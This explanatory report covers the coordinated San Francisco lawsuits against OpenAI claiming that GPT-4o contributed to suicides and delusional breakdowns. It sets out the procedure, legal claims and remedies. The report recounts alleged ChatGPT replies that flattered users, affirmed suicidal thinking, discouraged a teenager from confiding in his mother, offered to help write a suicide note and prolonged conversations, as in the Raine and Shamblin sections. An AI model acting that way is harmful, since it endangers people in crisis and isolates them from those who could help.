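# The lawsuits over ChatGPT-linked deaths in San Francisco and OpenAI's legal responsibility

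## The lawsuits and the San Francisco proceeding

The *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, or JCCP 5431) are a group of lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. Some plaintiffs are relatives of people who died, many by suicide. Others survived what they describe as delusions or breakdowns. All allege that conversations with ChatGPT caused the harm or made it worse. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

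These are civil cases over whether OpenAI must pay compensation. OpenAI denies responsibility. In the first suit, it blamed the user's misuse of ChatGPT. It has also argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, so the strict rules for defective products would not apply. There appears to be no public ruling on OpenAI's liability in any of the suits and no announced trial date, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what ChatGPT wrote and how it affected the people who read it are still allegations.

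Charbel Habib, a civil engineer from Rabieh, Lebanon, is one of the newer plaintiffs. His son Mathias died in April 2026 at age 15. Habib spoke about him for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, which opens by saying that anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988, the US crisis line.

The early suits all concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. A model is the program that writes a chatbot's replies, and companies replace it from time to time while the app keeps its name. GPT-4o ran ChatGPT during most of the conversations in these suits. The plaintiffs mainly complain that it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with and flatter users even when its replies were false or harmful. For example, if a user describes an imaginary conspiracy, a sycophantic model may congratulate the user on noticing it. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI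 designed the model in a way that produced such replies, and that the result was dangerous for people in distress.

### The first suits

Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died at 16, filed the first suit on 26 August 2025. They sued several OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors not yet named. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Later plaintiffs have mostly built on these claims.

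A wrongful death claim lets close relatives seek compensation for their own losses from whoever they hold responsible for the death. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even without proof that it was careless. In these cases, the plaintiffs allege either a design defect, meaning a flaw in ChatGPT's design that makes every copy unreasonably dangerous, or a failure to warn users of a risk that OpenAI knew or could have known about. Negligence does require proof of carelessness. The plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused harm as a result.

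On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. It responded in court three months later. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company told the court Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions.

The law firm Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that sues technology companies, prepared the Raines' complaint. In October 2024, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center had filed what the two groups describe as the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company, over Character.AI's chatbots. The Tech Justice Law Project later left the Raine case to Edelson, and the lawyers went on to disagree about how to run the litigation.

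On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. They concerned six adults and one teenager, and four of the seven had died by suicide. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

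News reports of these civil suits mention assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter because the suits cite criminal statutes to support their negligence claims. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim creates a presumption of carelessness. All four suits over deaths cite the California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and the Shamblin family's suit also cites the manslaughter statute.

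A ninth suit of a different sort arrived on 11 December 2025. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges, Fortune (2025) reported, that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped to direct them at his mother. First County Bank, as executor, brings the case for the estate, so the bank's name appears in the title. (Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, where, the Daily Journal reported, a judge refused to halt the suit in favour of the San Francisco cases.)

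| Suit | County | Person concerned | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | San Francisco | Adam Raine, 16 | Died by suicide |
| Shamblin | Los Angeles | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Died by suicide |
| Fox | Los Angeles | Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Died by suicide |
| Lacey | San Francisco | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Died by suicide |
| Enneking | San Francisco | Joshua Enneking, 26 or 32 | Died by suicide |
| Madden | Los Angeles | Hannah Madden, 32 | Survived |
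| Brooks | Los Angeles | Allan Brooks, 48 | Survived |
| Irwin | San Francisco | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Survived |
| First County Bank | San Francisco | Suzanne Adams, 83 | Killed by her son |

Six of these nine suits concern deaths and three concern survivors. The table lists two ages for Enneking because the lawyers gave both in the same document.

### Why one judge has all the cases

Each county in California has its own superior court, and by January 2026 there were suits against OpenAI in four of them. Four or more judges might have answered the same legal questions in different ways. To avoid this, California uses a coordinated proceeding, which puts similar lawsuits from several counties before one judge. Each family keeps its own complaint and claim for damages, and the judge may still have the trials held one at a time or in different places. The cases have not been merged into one lawsuit,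 although headlines often call them "consolidated", as does The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors.

On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing suit, the lawyers for the seven November plaintiffs petitioned to coordinate their cases with the Raines'. Under California's statute, a judge deciding such a request weighs whether common questions of fact or law predominate, the convenience of the parties and witnesses, how far the cases have advanced, the efficient use of the courts, the risk of inconsistent rulings, and the prospects of settlement. The petition, included with the judge's order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), addresses nearly all of these factors.

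The petitioners' main argument was that the eight cases were alike. They wrote that all the cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product, GPT-4o, and that all the deaths and injuries occurred in April 2025 or later. The plaintiffs all objected to the same features of ChatGPT, such as its memory for intimate details and its imitation of human empathy. The lawyers also expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each case. They estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would require deposing (questioning under oath before trial) at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Without coordination, many of these people would have to answer the same questions in case after case.

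The cases' timing and novelty also favoured the petition. None had gone far by mid-November, so there was little work to duplicate or discard. Appeals courts had said almost nothing about harm from chatbots, and no product liability case about a chatbot had gone to trial, so separate judges in Los Angeles and San Francisco would each have had almost no precedent to follow.

One objection to coordinating these cases is that the people involved had different histories and different conversations with ChatGPT, so a jury would have to decide in each case what ChatGPT contributed. The petitioners answered with precedent. In *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), a trial court had declined to coordinate some 600 suits over breast implants because the implants, makers, warnings and injuries varied. The appeals court reversed, since the lawyers could still prepare the suits better together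 and the judge could separate out any unusual case. If suits over several makers' implants belonged together, the case for coordinating suits over one company's chatbot was easier to make. This is a good argument for sharing the preparation, but the cause of each death would still have to be decided individually. The Volokh Conspiracy introduced the petition, which is an advocate's document, as "a partisan presentation".

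*How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026) notes that the Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, assigned a judge in December 2025 to decide the petition. The judge, Stephen Murphy of San Francisco, heard the lawyers on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition in an order dated 3 February.

At the hearing, OpenAI and Altman supported a request for coordination from plaintiffs who were suing them, while other plaintiffs, the Raines and First County Bank, opposed it. Murphy recorded these positions in his order but not the arguments for them. He gave his own reasoning in a few lines, finding that the cases were complex under the court rules and suitable for coordination. Edelson had filed both of the suits whose plaintiffs objected. This is consistent with the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming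 ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), which mentions objections from one plaintiffs' lawyer.

The practical stakes may explain why the parties divided as they did, though this is an inference. The Raines had sued more than two months before anyone else, and OpenAI had already responded to them in court, so joining a large group meant waiting for it. OpenAI had a motion for a stay (a pause in the proceedings) on the calendar for 19 February. Murphy stayed all the cases until a trial judge for the coordinated proceeding took over, and removed OpenAI's motion as moot. In the meantime, nobody could file motions about the exchange of evidence or press any challenge to the complaints. The lawyers' only remaining duty was to keep discussing existing disputes over evidence in good faith.

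### From 12 suits to 33

Murphy's order covers 12 cases. Eight come from the petition, and the other four are later suits that the lawyers had formally notified the court might be added. One of the four is First County Bank's, and the order identifies the rest only by name and county: *DeCruise* (San Diego), *Jacquez* (Alameda) and *Gray* (Los Angeles). A thirteenth plaintiff, Taylor Rose Knowlton, appeared on a spreadsheet that the petitioners emailed to the court before the hearing. Murphy found no sign of proper notice and left that case for the trial judge to consider.

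Published counts of the coordinated cases differ. Knowlton's case may explain why the Daily Journal reported 13 after the hearing. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) then described an "initial batch" of ten when the Judicial Council agreed to the coordination in March. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives the correct number, 12, but calls them all wrongful death suits, although at least three of the plaintiffs are alive and suing over their own injuries.

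The number of suits then grew quickly. There were about two dozen at a hearing in San Francisco on 24 July 2026, where plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). By December there were 33. Some of this growth was foreseeable, because the lawyers behind the petition had written in November 2025 that they were investigating dozens of further claims. The total does not measure how often ChatGPT harms its users, because it includes only people who have found a lawyer and filed. OpenAI counted more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

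The later suits are more varied than the first eight. On 12 May 2026 the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued in San Francisco over his death from an accidental drug overdose. They allege that GPT-4o acted as a "drug coach", according to the Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). In June a Canadian mother sued in a California state court over her daughter's suicide, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. At the end of October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued. Their central allegation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, is that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. It is not certain that all three suits have joined JCCP 5431.

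Survivors have also continued to sue. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a Californian with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. On 14 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) and its partner firms filed four suits in San Francisco. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the plaintiffs as James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the family of Mathias Habib. Works and Hill allege months of psychological manipulation that ended in psychosis, and both are recovering, according to an announcement by Tech Justice Law (2026). The group expected their cases and Habib's to join the coordinated proceeding, and Habib's has since joined. The coverage does not make clear how many of the 33 suits concern deaths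 and how many involve survivors.

This variety somewhat weakens the original argument for coordination. In November 2025 the petitioners' cases involved a single model and a few months of 2025. Mathias Habib died a year after the earliest death in the petition, and a suit over epilepsy medicine raises questions about medical advice that a suit over suicidal thoughts does not. The implant precedent suggests that a judge can manage such differences, if necessary by handling some cases separately.

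### The stages of the case

Every suit starts with a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's account of what happened and lists the legal claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a survivor, lists seven. Four of them concern design and warnings, with a strict liability claim and a negligence claim for each.

The defendant can respond with a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims because the law gives no remedy even if the alleged facts are true. The judge rules only on the law, so surviving a demurrer does not prove the plaintiff's allegations, and a plaintiff who loses may never get to present evidence. The petitioners expected OpenAI to file much the same demurrer in every case and to rely partly on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The judge could also consider at this stage whether ChatGPT is a product at all, a question the San Francisco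 Focal describes as central to the litigation.

Claims that survive go on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses. The plaintiffs can use discovery to obtain OpenAI's internal records on how it tested GPT-4o, while OpenAI can use it to obtain evidence about a user's life, including medical history and anything else that might explain the death. Both sides will then rely on experts, and the petitioners thought it "virtually inevitable" that each would ask the judge to exclude some of the other's experts. OpenAI could also seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

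A court with dozens of similar suits rarely tries them all. It usually picks a few for early trials, called bellwether trials, that show how the others may go. If juries award large sums, the defendant has a reason to settle the remaining cases. If juries reject the claims, many plaintiffs will give up or accept little. The choice of cases matters to both sides because a jury would hear different facts in a trial about a 16-year-old than in one about a 48-year-old man who survived. There appears to be no public decision yet on which of the ChatGPT cases will go first.

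California's coordinated suits against social media companies, which began in 2022, suggest how slowly the ChatGPT cases may move. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on the companies' demurrer in October 2023, in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). Almost three years later, the two sides were still arguing about what jurors should hear in an upcoming round of bellwether trials, including evidence of violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Swift, writing about the July hearing in San Francisco, also said the ChatGPT litigation could last for years.

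The losing side can appeal, and an appeal can end a whole class of claims. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against the social media companies (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). Appeals in the ChatGPT cases will go to the First Appellate District, which Murphy designated in his order. Its published decisions bind trial courts throughout California, so a ruling there on whether a chatbot is a product would affect cases well beyond these 33 suits.

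## The families' case against OpenAI

The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's replies to people in distress resulted from OpenAI's design. They say that people came to the app for ordinary reasons, that features OpenAI built to hold their attention turned it into a confidant, and that it kept talking with them about suicide when it should have stopped or brought in another person. Their case rests mostly on the stories of people who died, and the amount of public detail varies greatly. The Raines' amended complaint of 22 October 2025 is 54 pages long and quotes dozens of messages, while a procedural filing describes two of the other deaths in a few lines each.

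### Six deaths

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork. According to Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, he asked about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs, universities, medical careers and the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he wrote that he was lonely and anxious and felt no happiness. He felt nothing about the recent deaths of his dog and his grandmother. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk further. His parents allege that it did not suggest that he see a mental health professional.

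In December, Adam Raine wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT answered that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". His parents say this message should have triggered every safeguard OpenAI had. They allege that by January ChatGPT was instead discussing suicide methods with him, sometimes adding crisis resources before continuing to answer.

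By March 2025 Adam was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day. The Raines describe four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. He told ChatGPT about all of them and twice sent photographs of his injuries. ChatGPT replied with sympathy, and sometimes with first aid advice or a warning of danger, but it never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. The Raines also say it steered him away from people who could have helped. After one attempt he wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the mark and she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied, "You're not invisible to me." Three days later it told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her for now. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in view so that someone would stop him, it asked him not to.

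On 10 April Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT answered that they would carry the weight of his death, but added, "That doesn't mean you owe them survival." It offered to help him write them a letter. The Raines allege that it helped him take alcohol from their cabinet that night and later answered technical questions about his plan. Adam died on 11 April, and his mother found him a few hours after the last exchange.

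The Raines' main evidence that OpenAI could have intervened comes from its moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm. They allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number flagged per week rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. No flag led OpenAI to stop a conversation or contact his family. The software gave the last photograph Adam sent a self-harm score of 0%, which fits this account less well, because a safeguard based only on that image would not have triggered. The Raines reply that the system also had months of earlier messages.

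Amaurie Lacey, 17, also started using ChatGPT for help. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) quotes the complaint of Amaurie's father, Cedric Lacey, who alleges that the product caused addiction and depression and eventually advised his son on how to die. Tech Justice Law, which represents the father, says Amaurie grew psychologically dependent on ChatGPT over weeks before it gave him explicit instructions. He died on 2 June 2025. His father calls the death a foreseeable result of OpenAI and Altman's decision to cut safety testing short.

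Zane Shamblin, 23, first used ChatGPT for homework, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's note on the complaint. His parents say the upgrade to GPT-4o brought on his mental illness. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* summarises their claim that ChatGPT's messages then built up an intense trust and isolated him from the people he loved, before it wrote at length about suicide in affirming terms.

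The Shamblins' complaint includes a transcript of their son's hours-long final exchange with ChatGPT. Their lawyers say that ChatGPT repeatedly asked him whether it was time yet and suggested that his childhood cat would be waiting for him after death. At around 4 am he indicated that he was about to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, quotes ChatGPT's reply, which called him "brother" and ended "you did good". The Shamblins also allege that ChatGPT gave instructions, but the published account of their case emphasizes encouragement more than the account of Lacey's does.

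Far less is public about Joshua Enneking, whose mother Karen is suing, and Joe Ceccanti, 48, whose wife Jennifer "Kate" Fox is suing. In their petition for coordination, which San Francisco Superior Court later granted, the lawyers say both men died from harms such as "AI-related delusional disorder" and suicidal ideation, but they do not describe either man's conversations with ChatGPT. They use the same phrase for all five deaths in the petition, including Adam Raine's, although the Raines' own complaint does not allege that he was delusional, so the phrase gives little information about any one person. Both families allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide. To prove that, they will probably need to produce messages in which ChatGPT did so.

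The case of Mathias Habib, 15, differs most from the others. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems. His lawyers say that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations, and that he concluded from them that living meant suffering and death would free him. His father, Charbel, told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", Greek for a life lived well, came up 32 times in three sessions. Charbel believes ChatGPT persuaded his son, who was religious and found it hard to lie, that having such a character would make him suffer. Mathias had taken up painting, and on the back of one picture he wrote, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN."

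The lawyers say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for Mathias's death. They mainly fault ChatGPT for pursuing such subjects with a child at all. Charbel Habib thinks that AI will help to cure cancer, but he sees no point in letting it talk to 15-year-olds. He says Mathias had only a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months, so this case cannot rest on hours of daily use as the Raines' does. In their announcement, the lawyers do not say which model Mathias used or whether he told ChatGPT that he was thinking of suicide.

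### From homework to dependence

In the petition, the lawyers attribute the harm in all eight early cases to the same five features, in wording that also appears in the Raines' complaint. The Tech Justice Law Project helped write the first version of that complaint, which probably explains the shared wording. The emphasis on features also suits a design defect claim, because no two users receive the same replies and the plaintiffs need to point to something all users had in common.

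**Memory.** ChatGPT can save details from one conversation and use them in later ones. OpenAI promoted this as making the app more helpful over time. The feature was on by default, and Adam left it on. The Raines allege that it gradually built a psychiatric profile of their son, which GPT-4o used to write replies that would appeal to him. Memory made it easier for the software to pass for a close friend. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, and added, "But me? I've seen it all".

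The Raines also cite ChatGPT's memory feature as evidence that OpenAI had what it needed to protect Adam. They say the feature had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". They argue that if ChatGPT could use such details to sound caring, it could also have used them to recognise an emergency.

**Human-like manner.** GPT-4o wrote in the first person and used phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you". According to the Raines, this makes generated text harder to tell from real concern, especially for teenagers, whose social understanding is still developing. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint over another death, opens with "Trying Again Together", the title GPT-4o allegedly gave its chats with Alice Carrier. The title presents the software as a companion who shares the user's troubles. A user who sees it that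 way may believe that someone is looking after them when no person is reading the conversation.

**Sycophancy.** The Raines say that GPT-4o flattered and agreed with Adam even in a crisis. When he wrote that life was meaningless, it told him that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". Constant agreement may do little harm to a student choosing a university, but the plaintiffs argue that it makes suicidal thoughts seem reasonable to someone who has them. In the petition, the lawyers also say that a chatbot can strengthen delusions by repeating a false belief or failing to question it, and they cite several medical and psychological articles on such risks.

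ChatGPT's replies often end with a question or an offer to continue. The Raines allege that GPT-4o favoured replies that prolonged the conversation, particularly when Adam wrote about his feelings. Even when he asked about suicide methods, it added that it was there if he wanted to talk more. His use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours in March 2025, and in his last weeks he sent more than 300 messages in a single day. This rise is consistent with the allegation, but a teenager whose depression was deepening might have written more anyway, so the usage figures don't establish the cause.

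ChatGPT answers at any hour, including when family and friends are usually asleep. Adam wrote to it about his first attempt at 4:17 am, and his final conversation was at about 4:30 am. Shamblin also sent his last messages at around 4 am. The Raines quote ChatGPT's promise to be there with the "same voice, same stillness, always ready", which they say no human could match.

The lawyers argue that these features work together. Warm replies encourage a user to confide, and memory stores what the user says, which makes later replies feel more personal and leads the user to confide more. The user may also tell other people less, so nobody else learns of the danger. The Raines see this isolation in ChatGPT's advice about Adam's mother and in its offer to keep the subject "just here, just us".

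Allan Brooks, one of the survivors, alleges that ChatGPT served him as a "resource tool" for more than two years, then changed without warning and drew him into delusions, Ortutay reported. He says he had no earlier mental illness. If a jury believed him, it would have some reason to blame a change in the product.

The lawyers explain OpenAI's motives in slightly different ways. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021 to sue social media companies, makes a similar argument about ChatGPT. He told reporters that OpenAI had made it "to blur the line between tool and companion" to gain attention and market share. Meetali Jain, the founding director of Tech Justice Law, focuses more on the individual user. She says that ChatGPT exploits whatever a user most needs, which for Mathias Habib was a wish to better himself. Her explanation fits Habib's case more easily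 because it does not depend on long hours of use.

### The rule that OpenAI changed

Edelson PC, which now represents the Raines alone, also bases an argument on OpenAI's decision to replace its guidelines on self-harm. Those guidelines, from July 2022, required ChatGPT to respond to requests for self-harm content with a refusal such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, in conversations about mental health, the model should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and should not "change or quit the conversation".

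OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died. According to Edelson PC, the revision moved suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations. That section instructed the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The revised document still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The Raines say the instructions were contradictory because the model had to stay in a conversation about suicide without making matters worse. They argue that ChatGPT's last messages to Adam followed the new rules closely by acknowledging his feelings, reassuring him and keeping him talking.

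Jay Edelson, the firm's founder, told TIME (2025) that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The family's lawyers said the amended complaint changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. They would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Edelson had told Fortune (2025) in August that the trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT to win the AI race. The complaint links that decision to a rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year.

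The quoted rules show that OpenAI changed its approach, but not why. A company could tell a chatbot to stay in the conversation to increase use, or because it feared a flat refusal would make a desperate person feel rejected. The passages in the complaint do not mention engagement. To prove the motive, the Raines will probably need internal messages or testimony from the people who wrote the rules.

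### The safer designs

The Raines name several designs they say OpenAI could have used. The simplest is the old refusal, built so that users cannot get around it. They also say ChatGPT should automatically end a conversation when the user discusses self-harm or suicide methods, and direct the user to real help. Ending the conversation could leave someone alone in the middle of a crisis, and the referral would reduce that risk only if the person followed it.

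The Raines argue that such designs were feasible because ChatGPT already declines to provide the full text of copyrighted books, and they say OpenAI could have applied the same block to suicide. This is good evidence that OpenAI could make a model refuse particular requests. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI already had a way to end conversations, which is how the complaint describes the block. In one of the complaint's examples, ChatGPT declined to make an image of a public figure for Adam but then invited him to ask for something else.

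Another proposal is to alert someone when a user is at risk. The Raines want OpenAI to notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and they say it could have sent dangerous conversations to human reviewers or the authorities. An alert might have helped Adam, who lived with his parents and had written that he wanted someone to stop him. Parental alerts would not have helped adults such as Shamblin, Enneking and Ceccanti. Their families would have to argue for human review or a call to emergency services, which raises harder questions about privacy and false alarms.

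The Raines also cite an open letter that a group of clinicians published on 17 September 2025. The clinicians recommended that whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT say that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or, in the US, to the 988 crisis line. This is a more modest change than ending the conversation, and it would apply to adults as well as children.

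Other proposals would take effect before a crisis began. The Raines want age checks, parental consent for minors and warnings that users can become psychologically dependent. OpenAI announced parental controls after they sued, but in their October complaint they called these cosmetic because parents had to find the controls and turn them on. They also said OpenAI should have tested GPT-4o more thoroughly before release, especially in long conversations.

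### Claims, defendants and remedies

The eight early suits make largely the same legal claims:

| Claim | What the plaintiffs allege | Early suits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | GPT-4o's design made it unreasonably dangerous | All eight |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | OpenAI did not warn of dangers it knew or could have known about | All eight |
| Negligence in design and warnings | A careful company would have built safer features and told users about the risks | All eight |
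| Negligence per se, aiding suicide | OpenAI broke the law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide | Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking, Fox |
| Negligence per se, manslaughter | OpenAI and Altman committed manslaughter by releasing the product | Shamblin |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or misleading | All eight |
| Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongdoing cost relatives their companionship and support | The five suits over deaths |
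| Survival action | OpenAI owes what the person who died could have claimed | The five suits over deaths |

A survival action, unlike a wrongful death claim, covers the losses of the person who died. Matthew and Maria Raine use it to bring the claims Adam could have brought himself, including one for his suffering before he died.

In their failure-to-warn claims, the Raines say that a proper warning would have led them to prevent or monitor Adam's use of ChatGPT, and would have made him more sceptical of it. They saw no reason to suspect a tool that OpenAI marketed as safe for homework. Their lawyers will have to persuade a jury that the family would have noticed a warning and acted on it.

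The aiding-suicide claim is hard to prove because the statute covers only someone who acts "deliberately". Software has no legal intent, so the families would have to attribute that intent to OpenAI or to people working there. Involuntary manslaughter does not require an intent to kill. Tech Justice Law describes the Shamblins as the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter. In October 2026, it announced three suits that also include claims of manslaughter and invasion of privacy, without saying which plaintiff brings which claim.

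The Raines cite the aiding-suicide statute in their claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs use violations of other laws to challenge a business practice. As part of the same claim, Edelson PC argues that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence. The firm cites ChatGPT's open-ended questions and displays of empathy, which it says were an attempt to change Adam's feelings and behaviour. California generally requires a parent's involvement when a minor receives counselling, and the Raines say ChatGPT bypassed that protection too.

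The defendants include several OpenAI companies. The Raines describe OpenAI, Inc. as the nonprofit parent that publishes the Model Spec, OpenAI OpCo as the company that runs and sells ChatGPT, and OpenAI Holdings as the owner of the technology. The November plaintiffs sued the same three companies and Altman, as the title page of Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) shows. By February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court also listed OpenAI Group PBC as a defendant. Some of the newer suits that Bernard and Hendrix link to use the nonprofit's new name, OpenAI Foundation.

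The plaintiffs have to connect Altman to the harm, because a chief executive is not liable for a company's wrongs merely because he runs it. The Raines allege that he personally moved up the launch of GPT-4o and overruled employees who wanted more time for safety testing. They also sued up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors, whom they accuse of approving the early release or pressing for it. The Raines can name these defendants later if they identify them during discovery. The November plaintiffs said they also planned to add unnamed defendants.

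The Raines do not ask for a specific sum. They seek compensation for their own losses, including funeral costs, the support and household help Adam would have provided, and the loss of his company and affection. On his behalf, they seek damages for pain and suffering and a refund of his ChatGPT Plus subscription. They also want punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct and can far exceed the family's financial losses. To support that request, they accuse OpenAI of malice and of consciously disregarding children's safety.

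They also want the court to order changes to ChatGPT, including the age checks, parental alerts, refusals and automatic endings already described. OpenAI would have to stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without proper safety disclosures and submit to an independent audit every three months. In one passage of the complaint, the Raines also ask for OpenAI to delete models and training data built from minors' conversations that it obtained without appropriate safeguards. This could be the most disruptive order, since OpenAI might have to retrain or withdraw a model, but it is not in the list of requested orders at the end of the complaint.

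The Shamblins and Cedric Lacey also seek money and court orders. If a family won only damages, OpenAI could pay and leave ChatGPT unchanged, although the prospect of further payments would give it a reason to make changes. A court order could require OpenAI to change ChatGPT, which could affect users who have never sued.

### What the complaints leave out

Most of the full chat logs are not public, so readers see the messages that the plaintiffs' lawyers have chosen. The Raines found Adam's conversations when they searched his devices after his death. He had thousands of chats with ChatGPT over about seven months, and OpenAI disputes the Raines' account of how he used it. The transcript of Shamblin's last exchange covers several hours but does not include what ChatGPT wrote to him in earlier months. The published accounts of Mathias Habib's case come mainly from his father and the lawyers.

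The Raines' complaint seems selective in places. The lawyers quote one harmful answer at length but reduce ChatGPT's earlier resistance to a short note in brackets. They acknowledge that ChatGPT suggested reaching out for help each time Adam said he was about to die, but do not quote those suggestions. Their main account of his last exchange stops after a sympathetic description of his wish to die. More than 60 paragraphs later, they quote another part of it, in which ChatGPT wrote "before you lean into anything final" and asked him to talk. The Raines treat those words as an attempt to keep him engaged, but a defence lawyer could describe them as an attempt to delay him.

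The Raines allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. The complaint does not separate harmful replies from offers of help, so the total could include messages recommending a suicide hotline. It presents the moderation scores as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but does not explain how the lawyers obtained them. Three weeks after the amended complaint, the petitioners wrote that discovery had not begun in any of the cases. The lawyers may have run the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool themselves. If so, the scores would show what the tool could detect, but not what OpenAI saw at the time.

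The lawyers also read the 2022 guidelines broadly, as requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. The text they reproduce concerns requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which would cover questions about methods more clearly than a teenager's statement that he felt hopeless. They also give inconsistent dates. In most of the complaint, they say OpenAI abandoned the refusal rule in May 2024, four months before Adam became a regular user, but in one paragraph they put the change in February 2025.

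The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence of sycophancy, but leaves out the date. OpenAI was writing about an update that it released and withdrew in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. The admission may still help the Raines show that OpenAI's methods could produce a sycophantic model, but it does not describe the version Adam used.

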